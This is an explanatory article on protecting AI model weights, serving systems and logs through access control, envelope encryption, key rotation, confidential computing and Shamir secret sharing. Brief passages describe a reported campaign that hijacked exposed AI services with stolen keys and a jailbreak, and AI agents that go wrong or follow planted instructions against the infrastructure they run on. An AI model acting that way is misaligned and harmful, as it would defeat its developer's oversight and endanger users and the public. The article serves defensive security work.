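# Access control and key management for AI model weights, serving systems and logs

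## What has to be locked, and against whom

A company that develops a large AI model has to protect the model's weights, the serving stack and the logs. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's restrictions. The serving stack is the machines and software that load the weights, take in requests and return answers. The logs include users' conversations with the model and audit logs, which show who did what to the system. Access control means deciding which people and programs may read, use or change each of these. Key management means looking after the secret numbers that make encrypted data readable again.

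OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes model weights as sequences of numbers stored in one or more files. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study of weight theft and put the size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) in the terabytes. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

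Owners of other valuable secrets can often keep them offline. OpenAI gives the examples of cryptocurrency "cold wallets" and the root certificate authorities that vouch for websites. Model weights are almost useless unless they are online and decrypted, and researchers need copies on their own machines as well as on the ones that face the public. However, as RAND points out, most uses of a model don't require anyone to read out the whole file. Defenders can therefore give users an interface that returns only answers.

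### Credentials and encryption keys

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a token, an API key (the string a customer's program sends with each request), or a hardware security key that an employee plugs into a laptop. An encryption key is a secret number needed to read encrypted data. Despite their names, API keys and hardware security keys are both credentials, and neither decrypts the weights.

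A key management system (KMS) combines the two. It stores encryption keys, controls who may use them and records each use. To have something decrypted, a person or program presents a credential. The KMS first carries out authentication, which establishes who is asking, and then authorisation, which establishes whether that party may use this particular key for this purpose. An intern with a valid login passes authentication but should fail authorisation when asking for the weights. A thief with a stolen password also passes authentication and can then do whatever the password's owner could do, so careful limits on what each user is authorised to do also limit what a thief can do.

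The distinction between credentials and encryption keys matters most after a theft. A developer can revoke a stolen credential, and it stops working the next time a system checks it. A thief with a stolen encryption key can keep using it on any computer, because decryption doesn't require the developer's systems. If the thief also has the encrypted file, changing the key protects only the copies that the thief doesn't have. Designers therefore try to let people use keys through credentials without seeing them. They keep the most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and is built not to release them. They also arrange keys in a chain, where a data key encrypts the data, a wrapping key encrypts other keys, and a root key is at the top.

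Despite these measures, a stolen credential is still dangerous. A thief whose credential permits decryption can have the KMS decrypt the weights without having the key, at least until the developer notices.

### One request through the system

Most of the work with keys happens before the user types anything. The weights are encrypted in storage. When a server starts, a loading program needs permission to fetch the file and to have the KMS unlock the data key. It should get both permissions through a workload identity, a short-lived credential issued to a program based on what it is and where it runs, so that no employee's password is involved. The program then decrypts the weights and moves them into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic.

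*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the weights as a stable, read-only store that the server loads once, reads on every pass through the model and never changes. A single deployment may answer millions of requests this way. Encrypting the disk protects only the copy on the disk, because a readable copy stays in the accelerators for as long as the service runs.

The developer often doesn't own those accelerators. As Jain and colleagues explain, developers who rent from cloud companies keep control of the software but give up physical control of the hardware. Cohere's *Security Model* names four parties in the path of a typical hosted request: the infrastructure provider, the layer that runs the model, the company that supplied the weights, and the operator of the service. Without special precautions, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host machine's memory.

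The special precaution is confidential computing, which runs a program in hardware whose memory is encrypted and which the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. A KMS can require that statement and release keys only to software it has been set up to trust. Anthropic's stated goal is for data to be readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy, and its reasons include the security of the weights and the privacy of users. The protection is less complete on accelerators. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between processor and accelerator and restrict who may read the accelerator's main memory, but the weights in that memory remain unencrypted because encrypting them would slow every access too much.

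When a request arrives with an API key, the serving stack authenticates the customer, checks which models and how much use the account allows, and typically screens for abuse. The model computes an answer and the software sends it back. Both the request and the answer have to be readable inside this software. In principle, no human needs access to anything at this step, but engineers do deploy new versions of the serving software, and someone who can change what runs on these machines has more power than someone who can only log in to them.

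Last, the system writes a record. The program that writes it needs permission to add entries, but not to read or delete old ones. These entries can reveal a lot. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs models from various companies through a service called Bedrock. It offers Bedrock customers a log of the model's inputs and outputs.

Bedrock is also a working example of different parties holding different layers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the model maker's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The maker has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. This separation is the default, but there are exceptions. AWS's *Data retention* lists a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allows Amazon to keep customers' data and share it with the maker. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon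 itself may store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. A customer who cares about the separation therefore has to check the terms for the particular model.

### What a compromise costs

Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this point in the *International AI Safety Report* about models that developers publish deliberately. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users but does not remove the copies already made. They add that theft may bring the same risks without any of the mitigations that a careful publisher would have put in place. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft.

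Stealing a model's weights also lets a thief escape the developer's safeguards. Anthropic was able to ban accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, because it oversees the system they run on, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A thief running a private copy has no account to ban, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

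How much harm stolen weights could do depends on the model. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, made a very strong claim in the summary of a conference talk. He said that models of the class of Anthropic's Mythos will give defenders a permanent advantage by catching security bugs before software ships, but that if the weights leak "the advantage inverts overnight". He was arguing for confidential computing at a conference on the subject, and a permanent advantage seems doubtful for either defenders or attackers. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best freely downloadable ones. If the gap is still about that size, a thief gains a head start of some months, which could be enough to do serious harm with a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

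Weights need protection from alteration as well as theft. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of altering them. A developer can recover by restoring a clean copy, provided somebody notices the change.

A thief who steals only the *use* of a running model can lose it much more easily than a stolen copy of the weights, because an owner who discovers the theft can revoke the key or close the open server. Help Net Security reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) that researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service and received the complete instructions of an attack program that hunts for such services. The program was meant to plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, while the owner of the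 hijacked model paid for the computing. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests during the monitoring period, many of them attempts with stolen API keys.

The hijackers in that case had also written a long jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. They needed one because an API key let them send requests but gave them no control over how the model ran. An intruder who controls the serving stack can disable the filters, rewrite the standing instructions or stop the logging. The same machines also hold the weights in readable form. In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 standards, Anthropic distinguishes measures against misuse of a model from measures against theft of its weights, and an intruder with control of the serving stack threatens both kinds of protection.

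Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so it needs no copy of the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from American agencies that six China-based firms had used it to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Closing a firm's account stops it from collecting more answers through that account, but the firm keeps the ones it already has.

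When logs leak, the harm falls mainly on users. Anthropic says the things people type into Claude include proprietary code and confidential business strategies. If the company changes its passwords the next day, that doesn't help a customer whose plans are already public.

Altering logs can hide a theft of the weights. RAND observes that the size of the weights makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, since terabytes of data have to be transferred. Detecting the copy this way depends on trustworthy records of what was moved and which credential was used. If an intruder erases those records, the developer may not know that a copy exists, or may know but be unable to tell which credential to revoke. Permission to delete audit logs can therefore be as dangerous as permission to read the weights, though it looks routine.

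### Who might get in

RAND counted 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories running from password guessing to military takeover, and found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. It also graded defences in five security levels according to the strength of the attacker. For the purpose of handing out access, it is enough to know who might be holding a working credential:

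- Outsiders with stolen credentials. In July 2026 three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the company's main store of code, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI said that the weights are not kept there.
- Employees. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.
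- Suppliers. OpenAI names cloud engineers and datacentre technicians, along with adversaries who abuse their credentials or recruit them.
- States, which can combine all of these routes. A letter to AI companies from Senator Banks's office (2026) treats Chinese government hackers as highly motivated to get around access controls, and asks how the companies vet staff with privileged access.
- AI agents, meaning models that act on their own through other software and hold credentials in order to do so.

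AI agents are the newest group to guard against. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security needs most. Frameworks for controlling what agents may do ranked third for importance, and working out how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell products in this area, a conflict they disclose and put before independent reviewers. The concern is reasonable even without the ranking, because an agent that goes wrong or follows instructions planted by an attacker is already inside the system with a valid identity.

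Authentication doesn't stop an employee or an agent, because both are who they claim to be, so authorisation has to limit what they can do. Under least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve an action. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* describes a version in which nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an engineer must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a reason. A k-of-n quorum generalises this by requiring at least k of n key holders to act together, for example any three of five. Approvers are sometimes unavailable when a system fails, so organisations also keep break-glass access, an emergency route that bypasses the normal approvals and sets off an alarm when used.

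A developer has to decide whether one administrator credential should open the weights, the serving stack and the logs, or whether each layer should have its own encryption keys, credentials and approvers. A single credential is simple to run and is the only thing to revoke in an emergency, but whoever steals it can copy the model, switch off the safeguards and delete the evidence. With separate controls, a thief has to succeed more than once. A developer that separates the layers also has to decide what they can safely share, because separation adds little protection if all the credentials sit on the same laptop or all the keys depend on the same key management system (KMS) administrator. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several protections that depend on the same thing. Separate controls also mean more keys to lose and more ways for a developer to lock itself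 out of its own systems.

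## How a hierarchy of keys protects weights

Cloud companies use envelope encryption, which means encrypting one key with another. This avoids most of the problems of encrypting a whole model with one key and giving that key to every server that runs it. Each server could then decrypt every copy of the weights, and replacing the key would mean re-encrypting the whole model.

Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes a method in which a program on the developer's own machine generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts a piece of the weights with it. The program then has the KMS encrypt, or "wrap", the data key with a wrapping key. It stores the wrapped data key near the encrypted piece and keeps no unencrypted copy of the key. To read the piece later, a program has the KMS unwrap the data key, then decrypts the piece itself. Because the wrapping key never leaves the KMS, a thief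 who copies the storage disk can't decrypt the data keys or the weights on it.

The weights never go to the KMS. Alibaba Cloud's *use envelope encryption* explains that sending large amounts of data there adds network delay and moves sensitive material off the machine. Google Cloud also limits each request to 64 KiB, so encrypting a 1 TB model through its KMS would take more than 15 million requests.

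The wrapping keys also need protection. In the simplest design, a root key inside an HSM encrypts them. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), draft guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes HSMs with sensors that detect signs of tampering, such as changes in voltage or temperature. These HSMs erase their keys if someone tries to break in. The draft was open for comment until February 2026 and would replace NIST's May 2020 version.

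Real systems can have more layers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* describes a chain of six keys for customers who choose hardware protection. The data key is at the bottom, and the customer's wrapping key, the only key the customer controls, encrypts it. The next four keys, in ascending order, are a wrapping key for the HSMs, a master key for the KMS, a master key for Google's internal key service, and a root key. Anyone with a root key can decrypt everything below it, so some organisations split it among several people.

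### Replacing a key

Suppose a developer divides a 1 TB model into 256 pieces of about 3.9 GB and encrypts each with its own 32-byte data key. The data keys total 256 × 32 = 8,192 bytes. To replace the wrapping key, the KMS unwraps the data keys with the old one and wraps them again with the new one. This re-encrypts about 8 KB and leaves the encrypted weights unchanged. To replace the data keys, the developer has to decrypt and re-encrypt the full terabyte, roughly 120 million times as much data.

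Replacing the wrapping key takes little work because the data keys stay the same. For the same reason, replacing it doesn't stop a thief from using data keys they have already copied.

| What the thief has copied | New wrapping key (about 8 KB of work) | New data keys (1 TB of work) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights and wrapped data keys | Helps, if the developer also destroys the old wrapping key | No effect on the stolen copy, which still depends on the old wrapping key |
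| Readable data keys, but no weights | No help | Helps, if no old encrypted copies survive |
| Readable data keys and encrypted weights | No help | No help |
| Readable weights | No help | No help |

Old backups complicate the cases where a new key does help. Programs store wrapped data keys near the data, so a backup from last year probably contains last year's wrapped keys. Anyone who can still use last year's wrapping key can open that backup. The developer therefore has to rewrap the keys in the backups as well, or delete the backups, before destroying the old wrapping key.

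Barker and Barker advise against encrypting more than a single file or disk sector with one data key, so that a stolen key exposes little. This limit is less useful for weights than for medical records. A clinic's software may need only one patient's file at a time, but a server needs the whole model, so a thief who controls the loading program gets all 256 keys.

### What happens when a server starts

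When a server starts, the loading program first fetches the encrypted pieces and their wrapped data keys from storage. After that:

1. The program presents its workload identity to the KMS, which checks that the credential is genuine and hasn't expired.
2. The KMS checks its policy to see whether this identity may decrypt with this wrapping key. Google Cloud lets customers set permissions on individual keys. Some systems also require attestation from the hardware at this point.
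3. The KMS unwraps the data keys and returns them over an encrypted connection. If the wrapping key is a hardware-protected one, the unwrapping happens inside an HSM.
4. The program decrypts the pieces into memory. Google recommends a form of encryption (AES-256 in Galois Counter Mode) that also detects changes, so decryption fails if somebody without the data key has altered a piece.
5. The KMS logs which identity used which key and when.

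Barker and Barker recommend keeping keys in readable form for as short a time as possible and never letting people see them. The program should therefore erase the data keys from memory once it has decrypted the weights. The log entry proves only that the KMS released the data keys to a program with a valid identity, because the KMS cannot monitor what the program does with them afterwards.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

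A developer has other things to encrypt and sign besides the stored weights, and Barker and Barker advise against using one key for several purposes. Using one key for two cryptographic processes can weaken either of them, and a stolen key does more damage if it has more uses. Different uses can also require keeping a key for different lengths of time. A developer needs a storage key for as long as it wants to read the data, which may be many years, but Barker and Barker suggest using a private signing key for one to three years at most and then destroying it, so that nobody can steal it and forge signatures.

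Encryption alone doesn't stop a thief with a stolen data key from altering the weights and encrypting them again, and the altered weights would decrypt without an error. RAND lists digital signatures among its controls for detecting unauthorised changes. The developer signs the finished model with a private key, and each server checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. To get altered weights past this check, the thief would also need the private key, which the servers never have.

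Logs need their own wrapping key because an employee who investigates abuse has to read some users' conversations, and permission to decrypt those shouldn't also let the employee decrypt the model's weights.

If a backup depends on the same wrapping key as the working copy, losing that key makes both unreadable. Giving the backup its own key avoids this, but a thief then needs only one of the two keys to open the weights. Barker and Barker favour keeping archived keys apart from operational data, with copies in physically separate places, and they allow for encryption keys used only for the archive. A separate backup key seems worth the extra risk if the model would be expensive to train again and very few people can use the key.

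Developers can also use separate keys for each environment, because different people and programs use the weights in training runs, research experiments and public services. Many researchers need to work with copies of the weights. If those copies share a wrapping key with the production model, a researcher with permission to decrypt a copy also has permission to decrypt the production model.

Separate wrapping keys do not fully separate a production model from a research copy if both copies use the same data keys. This happens when the research copy is made by copying the encrypted files and rewrapping their data keys with the research wrapping key. That method takes the least work, because only about 8 KB has to be rewrapped, but someone who steals the data keys from a research machine can then decrypt the production files. Google Cloud advises generating a new data key every time a program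 writes data. Following that rule when making the research copy would solve the problem, but it would require re-encrypting the terabyte.

A separate wrapping key for each model limits the damage further and lets a developer retire one model without affecting the rest. Ten models in three environments would need 30 wrapping keys, not counting the keys for signing, logs and backups. Software can create and assign that many keys, but a person doing it by hand would soon make mistakes.

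Some systems calculate their keys from a single master key. Barker and Barker point out that such keys are only as secure as the master key, because anyone who has it can calculate the others.

### From creation to destruction

Barker and Barker describe five states that a key can be in: pre-activation, active, suspended, compromised and destroyed. A new key is in pre-activation until its owner authorises its use, when it becomes active. The owner can suspend it, for instance to investigate a possible theft, and must mark it as compromised if its secrecy becomes doubtful. Barker and Barker require a record of every change of state, because a developer investigating a theft has to know which keys were usable at the time.

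Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, before anything has gone wrong. Barker and Barker say that their suggested time limits depend more on how well the owner controls access to the key than on the threat of code-breaking, which people often give as the reason for rotation. They would choose one year over two mainly because someone is more likely to gain access to the key in two years. Frequent replacement can increase the risk of exposure where people move keys by hand, since each transfer could expose one.

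Barker and Barker would limit how much data a stored file's data key encrypts, but let the key decrypt for as long as anyone needs the data. Google Cloud says that data keys need no rotation if programs generate a new one at every write. That suits files that change often, but a finished model's file doesn't change. Under this rule, its data keys last as long as the model does, and a copied key stays useful for just as long.

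Rotating a wrapping key may also leave existing data dependent on the old key. According to Google Cloud, the effect of rotation on its platform depends on the service. Spanner, a database, re-encrypts the data key, as in the example above. Cloud Storage, which holds files, uses the new version of the wrapping key only for new files, and older files still depend on the old version. A developer that keeps its weights there could rotate its keys every year without changing how any existing model is encrypted. An auditor should ask a developer that claims to rotate its keys whether it also rewraps the old data keys.

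A developer that suspects a theft can revoke a key before its scheduled end. If several parties hold the key, the developer has to tell all of them to stop using it. If the key is a wrapping key that exists only in a KMS, the developer can disable it there, and the KMS will refuse further requests to use it. Servers that have already loaded the model no longer need the key, so they keep running but fail the next time they restart. To stop the model immediately, the developer also has to shut down those servers. A developer that disables a key by mistake may not find out until a server restarts.

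Barker and Barker's draft lists symmetric wrapping keys used for storage among the keys that an owner must destroy immediately on suspicion of compromise. Taken literally, this rule would make every data key wrapped under them unreadable, including keys for data that the owner still needs. It may be an oversight, because the draft elsewhere allows an owner to keep decrypting with a compromised key under controlled conditions. A developer would be wise to rewrap its data keys under a new key before destroying the old one.

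### Erasing a model by destroying its key

Deleting a large model properly is difficult because the developer has to find every disk and backup that holds a piece of it. Destroying the key is much quicker. If every copy of the weights is encrypted and every copy of the data keys is wrapped, destroying the wrapping key makes all of them unreadable at once, including any encrypted copies the developer has forgotten. Barker and Barker suggest this method, which they call cryptographic sanitization, for large volumes of encrypted keys, and developers can also use it on users' records.

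Key destruction works only if no copy or trace of the key remains. Barker and Barker warn that ordinary deletion may leave traces, that an owner may have to overwrite a key several times, and that a key held in memory for a long time can become "burned in". They suggest recording who shares a key when making copies, so that the owner can find the copies later. Cloud services also make copies. Google Cloud fully backs up its KMS data every day, on disk and in archival storage. These backups are encrypted, but a customer who relies on key destruction should still find out how long the provider keeps them.

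The developer also has to check whether the data keys were wrapped under any other key. If someone rewrapped them for a research copy, the research wrapping key can still be used to decrypt the model after the original wrapping key is destroyed. If one wrapping key covers several models, destroying it makes all of them unreadable, which is another reason to give each model its own.

An attacker or a careless administrator can erase a model by destroying the key needed to decrypt its weights. Google Cloud's automated key service therefore lets one identity use a key and a different one manage it, so a server that can decrypt the weights has no permission to destroy the key.

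### What encryption at rest leaves open

All of this is encryption at rest (encryption of stored files), which doesn't protect against misuse of a program that has permission to decrypt. If an intruder changes the loading program to send the weights elsewhere, the program still has a valid identity, passes the policy check and receives the data keys. The KMS log looks the same as for a normal start. Barker and Barker say that attackers may get keys faster and with less effort by breaking into a system than by attacking the cryptography, so a longer key or a stronger cipher would make little difference here.

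The key hierarchy also doesn't protect unencrypted copies of the weights. A training run saves snapshots, engineers convert models into smaller versions that run faster, and a researcher may download a copy to test something. Any of these can leave readable weights on a disk. RAND recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, and maintaining a central inventory of production models. The inventory should also cover training and research, where forgotten copies are more likely to be.

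### Locking the model itself

To make a stolen copy useless even if it isn't encrypted, some researchers alter the weights so that the model works only for someone who has a secret. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, AdaLoc. It relies on the fact that a network's performance tends to depend mostly on a small share of its weights. AdaLoc selects some of these weights, records their positions and values, and sets the weights to zero. The record serves as the "key", and writing the values back restores the model. When the owner trains the model further, AdaLoc changes only the selected weights, so the same lock still works and the owner doesn't have to redistribute the whole model.

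Wang and colleagues tested AdaLoc on six kinds of network, three for images and three for text. On CIFAR-100, a test of sorting pictures into 100 categories, a locked model without its key was right 1.02% of the time, about as often as guessing. With the key, models did at least as well as ones the owner had fully retrained. Earlier locks were much worse at keeping out unauthorised users, leaving models up to 87.01% accurate without the key according to the paper's abstract, and 76–93% accurate according to its introduction.

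This isn't encryption, and Wang and colleagues say that their key is not cryptographic. A thief who steals a locked file can read nearly all of the weights, whereas an encrypted file would reveal almost nothing about them. The thief could then train replacements for the missing weights that work well enough, without recovering the original values. Wang and colleagues consider attackers who try this with a limited amount of data, and argue that reconstructing the missing weights is computationally infeasible. But the 1.02% figure is for a model that nobody has tried to repair. The networks were also tiny compared with a frontier model, and it isn't clear that the results would carry over.

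Locking is meant mainly for models that run on somebody else's hardware. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on users' devices. Half of the defences were meant to protect the owner's intellectual property, but only about a quarter of the attack papers covered that subject, so few people may have tried to break these defences. For a developer that runs its own service, locking could add some protection to stored copies. But the missing values must be restored on a running server, so an intruder who reads its memory gets the unlocked model.

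## One credential for everything, or separate keys

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for protecting data on shared computers. Two bear directly on whether the weights, the serving stack and the logs should have one credential or several. The first, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes. The second, least common mechanism, is that designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder were mainly worried about shared software leaking information between users, but a login provider or key management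 service that all three layers of an AI service depend on is also shared machinery.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised keeping designs small and simple. People rarely notice an unwanted access path during normal use, so they have to find it by inspection, and thirty keys take longer to inspect than one. The principles conflict here, and Saltzer and Schroeder regarded them as warnings rather than absolute rules.

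### Separate keys for separate assets, or several keys on one

A developer can give each asset its own key. Saltzer and Schroeder compare data under a single protection mechanism to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. If the owner divides the diamonds among three vaults with different combinations, a thief who learns one combination gets only a third of them, though each vault is still as easy to open as the original.

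A developer can also put several keys on one asset, for example by requiring two people to approve any use of the key to the weights. This makes the weights harder to steal, but also harder for the developer to use, because either person may be ill or on holiday.

Separation of privilege supports requiring several keys for one asset, while using a different key for each asset is closer to least privilege. A developer that uses separate keys for the weights, serving systems and logs limits what a thief can open with one stolen key, but doesn't make the weights themselves any harder to steal.

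### How much separation helps

Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing any given key. With one shared key, the developer has a 5% chance of losing all three layers. With three independent keys, the chance of losing at least one layer rises to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, but the chance of losing all three falls to 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

| Arrangement | At least one layer lost | All three lost |
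|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 5% | 5% |
| Three independent keys | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Three keys, with 2 of each key's 5 points from a shared cause | 10.7% | 2.0% |

Every row has the same average number of layers lost per year, 0.15, but separation makes small losses more common and total losses much rarer. Separation is better if one thief controlling all three layers is more than three times as bad as one thief controlling a single layer, which seems likely here.

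Assuming a 5% chance of theft understates the risk of sharing a key. If three teams use the key on their own machines and each independently has a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of theft is 14.3%, and the thief gets access to everything.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of separate keys by assuming that a thief needs the weights key to get the weights. The serving machines hold the weights in readable form, so a thief with full control of those machines may not need that key. In that case, a thief can get the weights by stealing either the weights key or the serving key, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A thief who steals both the serving and log keys can get all three layers. The chance of that is 0.25%, which is twenty times the figure in the table but a twentieth of the 5% for a shared key. Unless some other barrier keeps the weights away from whoever runs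 the servers, a developer should guard the serving credentials as carefully as those for the weights.

### Common-cause failure

The very low figure for losing all three layers depends on the thefts being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose that 2 percentage points of each key's 5% chance of theft come from one shared cause, such as a break-in at the login provider that all three teams use. That break-in has a 2% chance and exposes all three layers. In the other 98% of cases, each key has about a 3.06% chance of being stolen separately. The chance of losing all three layers is therefore 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306³, or about 2.0%, which is 160 times the chance with independent keys.

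Nearly all of the 2.0% comes from the login provider. Adding a fourth or fifth key that depends on the same provider, or protecting each key better, would barely change the total. Halving the chance of a break-in at the provider would cut it to about 1.0%. Once a developer has a few separate keys, it should usually focus on finding the dependencies they share.

Separate keys can still fail together for reasons that are easy to overlook. One administrator may be able to reset the passwords of all three teams, or separate key servers may run the same software, so that one bug could compromise them all. RAND lists single sign-on, which lets employees reach many systems through one login, among its measures for a developer's general systems. That is sensible for email and calendars, where the likely alternative is weak, reused passwords, but it would be a bad way to protect the weights and the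 audit logs if it were the only control on access to both.

RAND recommends four independent layers of security at the second-highest of its five levels and eight at the highest, because it expects the strongest attackers to have many zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about). It also wants testers to attack each layer separately and to count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer. The attacker would get through four independent layers 6.25% of the time and eight 0.39% of the time. But if there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that defeats all eight together, the attacker gets through about 2.4% of the time, or about six times as often as with eight independent layers. Adding more layers with the same flaw could never bring that below 2%.

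A developer can trace each credential back to every person and system that could issue, reset or copy it, and see whether the same ones keep appearing. It can't measure these shared causes precisely, and the 2% figures are invented.

### The case for central control

The strongest arguments for central control concern the chance of theft, which the calculation holds fixed at 5%. A team may look after three systems less well than one because its attention is divided. If that raises the chance of theft to 10% per key, the key to the weights is twice as likely to be stolen as a single well-guarded key. The chance of losing all three layers would still be only 0.1%, but a developer that cares mostly about the weights might reasonably prefer the single key.

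Central control gives defenders fewer places to watch. When an employee leaves or a laptop goes missing, one administrator can revoke every permission at once, without relying on several teams to keep their lists up to date. One policy also avoids the gaps that appear when teams write their own rules. Forgotten keys may be the most important practical problem. A key that someone created for an experiment two years ago can still open a copy of the model, even if nobody is monitoring it. RAND therefore recommends securing all encryption keys in a key management system and managing weight storage centrally.

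However, a developer can have these benefits without a single secret that opens everything. A KMS can hold thirty wrapping keys under one policy, with one record of their use and one place to revoke access. The program that loads the model may use one of those keys, and the employee who investigates abuse may use another. Someone who steals that employee's credential can then read some conversations but can't decrypt the weights.

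The main difficulty is the administrator who can change the policy. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that finding out whether a user, O'Hara, could read a file means checking whether O'Hara has permission, then whether O'Hara can change who has permission, then whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to make that change, and so on. An administrator who can edit the KMS policy without anyone else's approval effectively has one credential for everything, even if the policy doesn't currently let them use any key.

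Requiring a second person to approve changes to the policy closes this gap, as long as an attacker can't easily control both people's computers. RAND recommends at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that gives access to the weights, so that an attacker who has broken into several employees' devices can't do both overnight. The same delay would make sense for new permissions to use the most important keys.

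Granting access should require two people and a delay, but one person should be able to revoke it immediately. A thief with the power to revoke access could shut down the service, though the developer can undo that if revoking access only disables a key and doesn't destroy it.

### Splitting a key into shares

A developer still has to protect the root key, however many keys it creates below it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) explains that such a key is safest from thieves in a single well-guarded place, but that one computer breakdown or sudden death can then make the data inaccessible. Keeping copies in several places prevents this but gives thieves more places to steal from. Shamir's solution was to divide the key into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

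Ordinary locks are impractical for enforcing a rule that several people must be present. Shamir cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are there. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With Shamir's method, each scientist needs only one share of a single key.

The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the key is 9 and the developer wants a 2-of-3 quorum. It picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 9 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 13, which means dividing each result by 13 and keeping the remainder. The three holders receive the values of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3:

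- f(1) = 14, which leaves 1.
- f(2) = 19, which leaves 6.
- f(3) = 24, which leaves 11.

The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives. The first two holders can compare their values, 1 and 6, to find a slope of 5. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the key is 9 modulo 13. The holders of 6 and 11 also find a slope of 5, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 6 − 10 = −4, which is the same key. The holders of 1 and 11 see a rise of 10 over two steps, so they get the same slope and key.

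The first holder knows only that the line has the value 1 at x = 1. For each possible key from 0 to 12, exactly one slope fits that share, and all the slopes are equally likely. The share doesn't rule out any key, so a faster computer wouldn't help. Real keys are far too long for arithmetic modulo 13, so real systems use a much larger prime. A quorum of three uses a parabola, because three points determine one, and larger quorums use more complicated curves.

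A developer can also replace the shares without changing the key by drawing a new line through the same value at x = 0. With a slope of 2, the new shares are 11, 0 and 2. A thief who combined the first holder's old share, 1, with the second holder's new share, 0, would calculate the wrong key, 2. But the holders have to destroy their old shares, because any two of them still give the right key.

Shamir pointed out that important people can have more than one share. In his example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque, and it gives its president three, each vice-president two and each executive one. That may be convenient for cheques, but it would be a poor choice for a root key, because anyone who stole the president's shares would have the whole key.

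### Choosing a quorum

Suppose that each share has a 5% chance of theft over a year and that each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the developer needs them. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Who can use the key | Thief gets enough shares | Developer has too few holders |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three, each with a full copy | 14.3% | 0.1% |
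| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A 2-of-3 quorum is better than a single holder at both preventing theft and keeping the key usable, and 3-of-5 is better still. Shamir recommended quorums like these, in which k of n shares are needed and n is 2k − 1, because they survive the theft of k − 1 shares and also the destruction of k − 1 shares. Requiring every holder to take part makes theft nearly impossible but would leave the developer unable to act about 40% of the time. Shamir also warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group.

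A company may underestimate the risk of being locked out. Security Magazine quotes Apostol Vassilev, who worked on NIST's reports about sharing keys, as saying that a single trusted person may become corrupt, but may also get sick or go on vacation. Those absences only delay access, but a holder can also lose a share permanently. If each of five holders has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of losing the key is 4.9% when all five shares are needed, compared with about 0.001% when any three are enough.

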